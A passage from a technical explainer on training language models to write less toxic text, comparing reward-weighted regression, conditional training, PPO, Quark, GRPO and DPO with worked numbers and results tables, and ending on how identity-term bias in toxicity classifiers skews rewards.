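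Subtracting a baseline from linear weights is riskier because it makes some of them negative. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that with a negative weight, training can improve the objective without limit by pushing the probability of one bad example towards zero. On a fixed set of samples, this eventually wrecks the model. The problem mostly disappears if new samples are drawn from the policy as it trains, because text that has become unlikely is rarely sampled again. For fixed samples, the paper multiplies each negative weight by π(c)/π₀(c), capped at 1, so that the weight shrinks towards zero as the bad text becomes less likely.

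Leaving out the negative examples keeps training stable but holds the model close to the distribution that produced the samples. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this limits progress until the model generates new samples.

### Fresh samples compound the effect

After one round of weighted training, the new policy can generate a new batch of continuations for the classifier to score and a second round to train on. With exponential weights, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Two rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.5, and ten rounds the same as one at β = 0.1. In the example, the probability of the toxic continuation falls from 20% to 9.6% after one round, 4.4% after two, and 0.005% after ten. Training longer on the original samples doesn't have this effect, because their target stays the same.

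With linear weights, the toxic continuation falls from 20% to 2.6%, 0.3% and 0.03% in three rounds. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that such rounds never lower the expected reward and eventually reach the highest possible value, provided that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. For a single scored continuation, the gain from one round has a simple formula:

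Gain in expected reward = variance of the reward / expected reward

The first round in the example gains 0.117 / 0.78 = 0.15. The second gains 0.02, because the rewards hardly vary once the insult has nearly gone.

The same formula predicts slow progress when toxic text is rare from the start, since the variance is then small. It also shows that more rounds will keep changing the model as long as any two continuations have different scores, because probability keeps moving to the one with the better score. After 48 rounds, the probability of the harmless sentence with a score of 0.1 would have fallen below 1%. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. To prevent it, developers have to stop early or keep the policy close to the original reference model. PPO and Quark, both covered in the next section, also keep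 drawing new samples as the model trains.

Štrupl and colleagues also correct the robotics paper's claim that an exponential transformation of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The transformation can change the best policy in tasks with several steps and random outcomes. The correction matters less here because, when a classifier gives each complete continuation one fixed score, the continuation with the highest reward stays the same.

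### The direct test on toxicity

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared reward weighting with four other ways of using a toxicity score. Their main experiment trained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. The classifier Detoxify scored every sentence of the training text, and the reward was minus its toxicity score. Besides ordinary training, they tried:

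- **Filtering.** Drop documents with an average toxicity above a threshold, and repeat the remaining ones to keep the amount of training the same.
- **Conditional training.** Put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence, depending on its score. When the model writes, start it off with the "good" marker.
- **Unlikelihood.** Train normally on sentences below a threshold, and train the model to give the tokens of the other sentences a low probability.
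- **Reward-weighted regression.** Weight each sentence by exp(r/β).
- **Advantage-weighted regression.** Do the same after subtracting a baseline, which an extra output of the network estimates for each token.

Each model then generated 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering had the second-lowest toxicity, and unlikelihood also reduced it a lot. Reward weighting and advantage weighting did similarly poorly. They reduced toxicity only slightly, and they moved the models' output significantly further from GPT-3's. The researchers used similarity to GPT-3's output as a rough measure of capability.

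The researchers also had an adversary search for prompts that make each model write toxic text. With the worst prompt it found for each model, average toxicity was 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. However, the unlikelihood model was very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, so some of its resistance may come from writing less coherent text. For all five methods, the average toxicity the adversary could produce was still rising after ten rounds of searching.

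The absolute numbers warrant caution for two reasons. First, Detoxify both supplied the reward and graded the output, the circular evaluation described earlier. This is probably a smaller problem here than in reinforcement learning, because the models learned from sentences people had written and couldn't search for new toxic text that the classifier scores as non-toxic. Second, most of the comparison used no prompt, so it doesn't measure how often harmless prompts lead to toxic continuations.

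### Why labels did so well

Given the "good" marker, an ideal model writes sentences in the same proportions as a dataset with the bad sentences removed. Conditional training therefore has the same target as filtering the data sentence by sentence, but the model still trains on the bad sentences and can learn grammar and facts from them.

This seems to conflict with the findings of Gehman and colleagues, whose labelled copy of GPT-2 was only slightly less toxic than the original. The studies differ in at least two ways. Gehman and colleagues labelled whole documents, and Korbak and colleagues found that labels on single sentences worked substantially better. Gehman and colleagues also added labels only during a short period of further training, after the model had learned to write without them. The lack of prompts probably helped too, since CTRL's Wikipedia label also worked better without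 one.

The threshold for a "good" sentence was also very strict. The appendix gives it as 0.00056, which must be a toxicity score because all the rewards are zero or negative. All three continuations in the worked example would count as bad. The label therefore separates bland text from text that is only slightly lively, and a model that writes only the blandest text will get very low scores. Readers may not notice some of the fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Still, the result doesn't seem to depend on this one experiment. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 got good results for toxicity after labeling only a fraction of the pre-training data.

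### Were the weights too mild?

The appendix also shows that both weighting methods used β = 1 for toxicity. The rewards lie between −1 and 0, so reward-weighted regression gives weights between exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and 1. The most toxic sentence in the training data kept 37% of the weight of a perfectly harmless one, and a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.5 kept 61%.

This limits what the method could achieve. If every sentence scores either 0 or 1 and toxic ones are rare, the toxic share falls to about 37% of what it was, which would lower average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0052. That is still almost five times the result of conditional training. For GPT-2's harmless prompts, the same weights would lower the risk that a continuation is toxic from 2.6% to just under 1%, and the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 48% to 22%. Further training on non-toxic documents already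 lowered GPT-2's probability to 23%.

The limit is even less favourable where toxic text is common. If 90% of the sentences that follow an insult are toxic, weighting toxic sentences at 0.37 and the rest at 1 lowers this only to 77%. So once a model with β = 1 has produced an insult, it will usually continue with toxic text.

Mild weights explain why reward weighting couldn't match the labels, but they don't fully explain the result. The weights allowed a fall of up to 63%, which is more than "slight", so the models seem to have done worse than they could have. Mild weights also can't explain the loss of capability, because training with nearly every sentence weighted close to 1 should be almost the same as ordinary training.

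A likely reason for the damage is the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each update. The table below gives batch sizes and average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which the researchers fine-tuned each model. It also includes results from the same paper for models trained to avoid writing personal data such as email addresses.

| Method | Toxicity: batch size | Toxicity: GLUE | Personal data: batch size | Personal data: GLUE |
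|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

In the toxicity experiment, the two weighting methods used batches 16 times as large as the others, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. The reward-weighted model scored 58.2 on GLUE, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pre-training. In the other experiment, where all the batches were the same size, advantage weighting did not lower the GLUE score and reward weighting lowered it by two points. The reward-weighted model in the toxicity experiment therefore seems undertrained, which would make it a poor test of whether weighting reduces toxicity.

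The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The tasks and the values of β also differed between the two experiments. The researchers chose batch sizes by comparing training losses, so smaller batches presumably did worse on that measure. They chose β from several values according to toxicity and closeness to GPT-3, which suggests that the others offered a worse trade-off, but they don't report toxicity for those values. In the simple two-score calculation, a β of about 0.4 would be enough to match conditional training. A run with that value and a batch size of 64 would settle much of the question.

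### Fine-tuning compared with pre-training

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether using the reward only in fine-tuning could work as well as using it from the start of training. They took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and trained them on the remaining text, about 1.6 billion or 300 million tokens respectively, with each of the five methods.

All the fine-tuned models were more toxic than the model trained conditionally from the start, and the gap was larger with shorter fine-tuning. The paper gives exact figures for personal data, where the score was 0.0013 for conditional pre-training, 0.0018 after the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 after the shorter one. Adversarial prompts also succeeded sooner against the fine-tuned models. For personal data, the adversary needed ten rounds to get as much from the conditionally pre-trained model as it got from a fine-tuned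 one in a single round.

Even the shorter fine-tuning used 10% of the training text, whereas the larger fine-tuned models that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.1% and 1.6%. But the models here are tiny, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the difference between polite and abusive text, so the gap could shrink with size. The comparison is a weak test of reward-weighted fine-tuning in particular, because the reward-weighted models again had β = 1 and large batches (512). The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results weren't competitive, though others have had more success with it.

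### Newer work on reward weighting

Interest in reward-weighted fine-tuning has revived since 2025, but for purposes other than reducing toxicity. Mukherjee and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to work through questions in several steps, using GPT-4o's grade for each conversation as the reward. They compared linear weights with a filter that keeps only the best conversations, and with a version that standardises the rewards by subtracting the average for each question and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardised rewards can be negative, so the lower bound no longer holds, but this version did best overall, with the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons.

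On ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was 38% before training, 70% with the filter, 79% with linear weights and 80% with standardised weights. This supports the idea that a filter loses information by treating all the examples it keeps as equally good. Training was also meant to raise the average reward, but on two of the six datasets, when the model had to write out its reasoning, the untrained model had a higher average reward than any of the trained ones.

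Filtering may waste less when the goal is to reduce toxicity than when it is to answer hard questions. A hard question has few good answers, so how much the model learns from each one matters. Harmless continuations are plentiful, and the differences among them are mostly noise.

Other papers change the weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Qin and Springenberg's method, which multiplies each example's weight by the ratio π(c)/π₀(c), limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. This restores part of the ratio that the lower bound replaced with a logarithm, so the bound becomes tighter as the policy moves. The paper's comparison uses competition mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* sets the weight to 1 minus the model's current chance of success, so problems the model can already solve count for less in training. *Anchored Supervised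 Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reward-weighted regression to link ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning in theory. Le Roux and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems. None of this work measures toxicity.

In the closest recent test, *Target Concrete Score Matching* (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model trained on short children's stories, and a toxicity classifier provided the reward. The fine-tuned model was less toxic than a comparable model that wrote several texts and kept the one with the best score. It also takes less compute to use, because it doesn't need the classifier after training. But simple stories are an easy setting, and the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

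Recent work on toxicity has mostly used methods other than reward weighting. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains on 10,000 online comments and adds a penalty to the loss whenever a small classifier detects toxicity in the model's internal state. Unlike a weight, the penalty can push the model away from toxicity while it still learns from a toxic comment. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues pair toxic sentences with rewritten versions and train with DPO, which lowers the probability of each toxic sentence relative to its rewrite. With positive weights, training still raises the probability of toxic sentences, only more slowly than that of harmless ones.

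## How much toxicity is removed when the model is trained on its own samples?

In *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), training GPT-2 Large on its own samples removed more than nine-tenths of its toxicity on harmless prompts, as measured by the classifier that supplied the reward. The probability of toxicity fell from 52% to 4.4% with PPO and to 3.5% with the paper's own method, also called Quark. People who compared the texts noticed a much smaller difference, mainly because they read random continuations, while the classifier's figure depends on the worst of 25. In a 2026 test on assistants, DPO cut the share of toxic continuations of hostile prompts by between 44% and 76%.

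### Why fresh samples help

Texts a model generated before training contain the faults it had then. Suppose they contain a lot of swearing and a little sarcasm. Once training has removed the swearing, most of the remaining toxicity is sarcasm, and the old texts include few examples of it. New samples contain the model's current faults in their current proportions.

Lu and colleagues trained one version of their model only on samples from the original GPT-2. Its toxicity probability on validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the version that kept sampling from the model being trained.

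### PPO, step by step

PPO works in rounds. At the start of a round, the policy continues a batch of prompts and the classifier scores each complete continuation. Every token aₜ then gets a reward of its own, which *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* writes out in full. With one reward R for the whole text, it is:

rₜ = (R if t is the last token, otherwise 0) − β · log(π(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ))

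The second part is the KL penalty, which applies to every token. R arrives only at the end, so it doesn't identify the word that caused a low score. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to estimate from the text so far how much reward is still to come. If V(sₜ) is the estimate before token t, the surprise at that token is:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with a factor λ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones (leaving out a further discount that many implementations set to 1):

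Aₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Here is an example with invented numbers and no KL penalty. The policy writes "is a selfish idiot" and gets a reward of 0.10.

| Words | Estimate before them | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| selfish | 0.68 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| idiot | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With λ = 0, the harmless words "is a" get almost no push, but only because the value model's estimates are good. With λ = 1, the advantage depends less on those estimates, but "is a" gets the largest push. Developers usually choose a value in between.

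The last step is the update. Let u be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the round began. PPO maximises:

min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function limits u to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%, a positive advantage stops pushing it up at 12%, and a negative one stops pushing it down at 8%. Each round starts from the policy the last one produced and uses new samples, so ten rounds at the lower limit would take the token from 10% to about 1%.

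At the start of each round, the probability ratio u is 1 for every token, so PPO's update is the same as reward-weighted fine-tuning with the advantage as the weight. But PPO weights each token separately, and many of the weights are negative, so it can directly lower the probability of an insult. Clipping and new samples keep the negative weights from ruining the model. With the KL penalty, PPO has the same target policy as exponential weighting with the same β.

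PPO takes a lot of compute because it has to run the policy, the reference model, the value model and the classifier. Lu and colleagues note that the value model often doubles the number of parameters to train.

### Quark: sorting samples into bands

Quark needs neither a value model nor clipping:

1. GPT-2 continues every training prompt, and Perspective API scores the results. They all go into a pool.
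2. The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five bands of equal size. Each band has a label, which is a new token placed in front of the prompt.
3. The model trains on texts from all five bands, each with its label, and with a KL penalty.
4. The model writes new continuations under the best label. These join the pool, the program sorts it again, and training continues.

After training, the model always generates text conditioned on the best label. The bands are relative, so the best label becomes stricter as cleaner text enters the pool, and a continuation that began in the best band can drop to a lower one.

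Quark is similar to the conditional training in the previous section, but it uses five labels instead of two and trains on fresh samples. It is also related to reward weighting, because in the first round an ideal model given the best label writes as if it had been trained with a weight of 1 on the top fifth of the samples and 0 on the rest. Later rounds repeat this selection on text that is already less toxic.

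Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. These are the results on validation prompts:

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Samples from the original GPT-2 only | 0.291 | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Training on the best band only | 0.115 | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Training on the best band only, without labels | 0.263 | 14.6% | 14.2 |
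| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 3.1% | 13.3 |

The version without labels is the closest to strict reward weighting, since it trains on only the best fifth of the samples. Its toxicity probability of 14.6% is far below GPT-2's, which suggests that simple weights can do well with fresh samples. The gap between this version and the one above it is puzzling, however. If the model trains only on the best band, the label is always the same and carries no information, so the two versions should behave alike. Some other difference between the runs probably explains the gap.

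Training on the best band alone gave the lowest toxicity but made the text less varied, cutting the share of distinct two-token sequences from 0.79 to 0.43. Removing the KL penalty reduced variety much less, so the lower-band text seems to have done more than the penalty to preserve it.

The new samples also need to be low in toxicity. When the current model generated its samples under random labels, expected maximum toxicity was 0.286, hardly better than with samples from the original GPT-2. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly prompting the model for its least toxic text and training on the results.

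### Results on GPT-2 Large

For the main test, Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested on 10,000 non-toxic ones, generating 25 continuations per prompt. They also tested the models on openings from WritingPrompts, a story-writing collection not used in training. "Distinct pairs" is the number of different two-token sequences divided by the length of the text.

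| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct pairs | Stories: toxicity probability | Stories: perplexity | Stories: distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 0.527 | 11.3 | 0.85 | 61.0% | 13.0 | 0.82 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 0.428 | 31.2 | 0.84 | 36.3% | 38.1 | 0.86 |
| GeDi (steering) | 21.7% | 0.363 | 60.0 | 0.84 | 5.0% | 91.2 | 0.86 |
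| DExperts (steering) | 12.8% | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 15.6% | 42.5 | 0.86 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 0.218 | 14.3 | 0.80 | 4.8% | 15.5 | 0.81 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.196 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 1.8% | 14.5 | 0.82 |

PPO and Quark produced less toxic text than the steering methods, and their text was much closer to GPT-2's usual output. The perplexity figures were computed with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, so methods that stay close to GPT-2's style score better. The models also improved on story prompts, which shows that the improvement wasn't limited to half-sentences from the web.

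The size of the fall in toxicity is less certain than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues copied the figures for every method except PPO and Quark from the paper that introduced DExperts, including GPT-2's 52%, and scored their own texts in the first half of 2022. If Jigsaw updated Perspective API between the two rounds of scoring, the update would account for some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90% on its own, given that rescoring the UDDIA texts changed their measured toxicity by 29%. The same classifier also supplied both the reward and the toxicity scores, so some of the improvement may come from the model exploiting the classifier's errors.

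PPO and Quark are easier to compare with each other, because the researchers ran both themselves. The gap between them, 0.9 percentage points over 10,000 prompts, is too large to come from the choice of prompts. But the researchers trained each model only once, so another run might have reversed the order.

### What human raters found

Lu and colleagues also showed raters pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from Quark and one from another model, and asked which was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They used 100 random prompts of each kind and three raters per pair. These are the results for toxicity:

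| Quark compared with | Web: Quark less toxic | Web: Quark more toxic | Stories: Quark less toxic | Stories: Quark more toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 12% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |

The raters' result of 21% against 7% looks modest beside the fall in toxicity probability from 52% to 3.5% because the two measure different things. Toxicity probability counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, while the raters read continuations picked at random. If every prompt carries the same risk, 52% corresponds to 2.9% per continuation for GPT-2, and 3.5% to 0.14% for Quark. The study had at most 200 pairs for each rival model. By the classifier's standard, 200 pairs would contain about six toxic continuations from GPT-2 and probably none from Quark. In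 most pairs, both texts were harmless, so the raters had no reason to prefer either.

Raters favoured Quark in 21% of the 200 pairs, or 42, which is surprisingly high given that only about six pairs had a toxic text from GPT-2. They were probably also reacting to milder rudeness that scores below 0.5. Some of the 42 must be noise, because raters favoured GPT-2 in 14 pairs. Still, a split of 42 to 14 is very unlikely to be chance, so the improvement over GPT-2 is real.

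The other comparisons are weak evidence about which method is best. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method on both kinds of prompt, but their table shows ties with PPO and with further training on non-toxic text. By the classifier's scores, toxicity probability is 36% for further training on non-toxic text and 3.5% for Quark. Per continuation, that is 1.8% against 0.14%, a difference of about three toxic texts in 200 pairs. A study of this size can't reliably detect such a difference. To compare two good methods, raters would need thousands of random pairs, or a sample with extra texts that are likely to be toxic.

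The raters found no sign that Quark had damaged the writing. They judged its text more fluent than GPT-2's in 26% of the web pairs and less fluent in 19%.

### Rewards for single sentences

When a single reward covers the whole text, the value model has to learn which parts are toxic. A classifier can provide some of that information because it can score unfinished text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* gives PPO a reward after every sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before the sentence is added minus its toxicity afterward.

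Suppose the running scores after three sentences are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.50. The rewards are then −0.05, −0.55 and +0.10, so the second sentence gets nearly all of the penalty. These rewards add up to −0.50, while the reward for the whole text would be 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The two totals always differ by 1, so both versions rank texts the same way and differ only in where the reward arrives. Both also have the same loophole, in that diluting an insult with harmless words raises the reward, as happens in the third sentence.

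The test used GPT-2 Large with four continuations per prompt, each of at most 48 tokens, and averaged three training runs:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.8 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.8 |
| PPO, reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| PPO, reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Sentence rewards lowered toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the whole-text reward, and left perplexity almost unchanged. Toxicity also fell faster during training, but sentence rewards required more calls to the classifier. These scores aren't comparable with those of Lu and colleagues, who took the maximum of 25 continuations instead of four, but the comparison within the table is fair. Since 48 tokens is only two or three sentences, even a rough indication of where the toxicity lies seems to help a lot.

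### Why reinforcement learning failed in another study

Korbak and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the comparison in the previous section because its results weren't competitive, but they don't explain why it did worse.

The most likely explanation is that their model produced too little toxic text to learn from. It generated most samples without a prompt, and their average toxicity was already 0.0141. If every text scored either 0 or 1, about 40% of batches of 64 samples would contain no toxic text. Lu and colleagues trained on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of which come from toxic sentences, so the rewards varied much more. Supervised methods don't need the model to generate toxic text, because the training text supplies examples of it.

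The other study also compared reinforcement learning with stronger baselines, which trained on at least 300 million tokens of scored text. Lu and colleagues compared PPO mainly with steering methods and a short period of training on clean text. The other study's model was also small, with 124 million parameters, about a sixth as many as GPT-2 Large, and PPO has many settings that can be chosen badly. No experiment has separated these explanations.

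In both studies, the method that did best uses labels to teach a model to tell good text from bad. That method was conditional training in one study and Quark in the other.

### GRPO: comparing samples within a group

Many developers have replaced PPO's value model with a simpler baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several continuations of the same prompt, and each one's advantage is:

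A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

All tokens in a continuation get the same advantage. These advantages are the standardised weights that Mukherjee and colleagues used for reward-weighted fine-tuning, but here they are applied to fresh samples, usually with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), which applies GRPO to several objectives at once, regards the normalisation as a good fit for noisy reward models because it reduces the effect of bias and scale. Subtracting the average does cancel an error that affects every continuation of a prompt equally. But dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the prompt is harmless. Consider two groups of four continuations:

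| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One insult | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, −1.73 |
| No insult | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.94 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

In the second group, a difference of 0.01 in a classifier's score leads to almost as strong a push as the insult does in the first. A reward of 1 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text would avoid this, but *Demystifying OPD* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is zero. At GPT-2 Large's rate of 2.9%, about 79% of groups of eight would contain no toxic continuation, and at Quark's rate, 99% would contain none. GRPO should therefore work better with prompts that often lead to toxic text than with randomly selected harmless ones.

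Training a model on its own samples suits the task of rewriting toxic text. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a model to rewrite abusive sentences so that they express the same opinion politely. The reward combines a classifier's estimate that the new sentence is non-toxic with its similarity in meaning to the original. They first fine-tune on a fifth of the available human rewrites, then use GRPO on toxic sentences without rewrites, and report better results than earlier systems. Rewriting is a different skill from continuing text safely, so a model that rewrites insults very well on request can still write one after an ordinary prompt.

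*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) used PPO to train GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to produce fewer toxic continuations. In every round, it estimated whether each sample would help or harm the policy and dropped those estimated to be harmful, about half of the total. This cut the total training time to roughly a quarter. The test used a different toxicity classifier from the reward, so it is less likely that the policy was only exploiting the reward classifier's errors. In a simple game where the researchers could check the advantages, many of the samples estimated to be harmful had an advantage with the wrong sign.

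*RL-IF* (2026) extends the estimate over several later rounds. On GPT-Neo, it lowered toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as the 2025 method. This suggests that the 2025 method was only about 1.5 times as fast as PPO in this test, compared with four times originally, so the size of such gains evidently depends on the set-up.

### DPO: learning from pairs

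Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model during training. Each example is a prompt with a preferred continuation w and a rejected one l, and the loss is:

Loss = −log σ(β · log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the previous section's target policy, for which r(c) = β · log(Z · π*(c) / π₀(c)). Subtracting one continuation's reward from another's cancels the unknown Z and leaves the expression inside σ. DPO therefore trains the policy by treating its own probabilities as the reward model.

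In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues built the pairs from the model's own output. The assistant first lists words that tend to signal toxicity in its writing. Whenever it produces one of them, it checks the sentence and rewrites it if it is toxic. The rewrite becomes the preferred text and the original the rejected one. They built the pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen samples and tested on 4,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same assistants on ParaDetox, a set of pairs written by people, and on pairs written by ChatGPT. These are the shares of toxic outputs:

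| Assistant | Before training | ParaDetox pairs | ChatGPT's pairs | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The model's own pairs did best every time, but they were also the only pairs from the same dataset as the test, which may explain part of their advantage. In a fairer comparison, another method received the same 6,000 prompts and used an external model to write the replacements. Toxic outputs from Llama 3.2 3B fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with that method and to 11.4% with the model's own rewrites, an advantage of only three percentage points.

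The model also writes the pairs only once, before DPO begins, whereas in PPO it generates new samples throughout training. Generating new pairs with the trained model and repeating DPO might reduce toxicity further. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, rose from 1.9 to 4.4 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell slightly for Llama 3.2 3B.

Other work changes how the pairs are chosen or used. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* picks the preferred answer using a simple classifier on one layer of the model's internal state, which takes only 500 comments to train. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) applies preferences to individual tokens, extending the idea behind sentence rewards to smaller units.

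### How current assistants are trained and tested

The companies that build the leading assistants treat toxic language as one of many kinds of unwanted output. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* groups hateful content with illicit advice in its tests. These tests check whether a model complies with requests for such material, not how it continues partial sentences from the web. The newer training methods listed by OpenAI (2025) include safe completion, deliberative alignment and an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the instructions a model receives by their source.

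Training is one of several safeguards. In a 2026 account of its model Astra, OpenAI describes trained refusals, separate classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of misuse. That passage is mainly about cyberattacks, but the same safeguards could catch abusive text that training has missed.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports tests on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. The model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved its behaviour. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic found weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and in some areas of child safety, which it largely fixed by changing the system prompt and planned to address in the training of later models. A test of the finished product therefore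 measures the combined effect of training and instructions, so a low rate of abusive replies can't be attributed to the reward alone.

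## What happens when the reward is biased against mentions of certain groups?

All of these methods move a model towards text that a classifier rates as harmless. If the classifier treats the name of a minority as a sign of abuse, harmless sentences about that minority get a low reward, and the model learns to write fewer of them. Researchers have found large side effects of this kind with data filtering and steering, but there is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. Some studies try to correct the bias, including Reinforce-Detoxify, which made GPT-2 far less toxic after prompts that name social groups. Its experiments don't show that the corrected reward caused this reduction, or that the model still writes about these groups when the prompt doesn't name them.

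### Why a classifier mistakes a name for abuse

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just for naming an identity, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. Classifiers learn this bias from the comments they are trained on. People who attack a group usually name it, so the names of frequently attacked groups are unusually common in abusive comments.

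Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 comments, 100 contain the name of some group:

| | Comments | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and insult | 55 | 55 | 100% |
| Name, no insult | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| Insult, no name | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Neither | 855 | 95 | 11% |

Overall, 60 of the 100 comments with the name are toxic (0.60), compared with 140 of the 900 without it (0.16). But among comments with an insult, the toxicity rate is the same with or without the name, as it is among comments without an insult. The whole gap of 0.44 exists because insults are more common in comments with the name. In causal inference terms, insults confound the relation between the name and toxicity.

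To estimate the effect of the name itself, one can compare comments with and without the name, separately for those that contain an insult and those that don't, and then weight the two groups by their share of all comments. An insult occurs in 10% of comments. If every comment contained the name, the expected share of toxic comments would be 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.20. It would also be 0.20 if no comment contained the name, so the average treatment effect of the name is zero.

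This conclusion rests on three assumptions. First, apart from insults, comments with and without the name must be alike in everything that affects toxicity. If those with the name also contain more threats, the comparison has to account for threats too. Second, the name must not cause the insult. This is reasonable if a hostile writer chooses both, but if naming a group provoked people into insults, comparing comments with the same insults would hide part of the name's effect. Third, the data must include comments with and without the name, both among those that contain insults and among those that don't.

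Finally, the toxicity labels must be correct, and often they aren't. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain that crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English tend to mislabel it as toxic. Comparing comments more carefully can't correct these errors.

Even if all this holds, effects in single sentences can average out to zero. "Wasps don't belong in this town" is harmless, but replacing "wasps" with the name of a religious group makes the sentence hostile.

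If a classifier recognised every insult, the name would not improve its predictions. Real classifiers miss some insults, for instance because of unusual spelling. Suppose that a classifier recognises only 60% of insults, whether or not the comment contains the name. Among the comments in which it finds no insult, 27 of the 67 with the name are toxic (40%), compared with 113 of the 873 without it (13%). The name now helps to predict the label because comments that contain it are more likely to include an insult that the classifier has missed. Training will therefore teach the classifier to give a harmless comment a score of about 0.40 if it contains the name and 0.13 if it doesn't.

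### How the bias changes the model

Now suppose that this classifier supplies the reward, which is 1 minus its score. Weighting each probability by exp(reward/β), as before, gives the policy that training should end up with:

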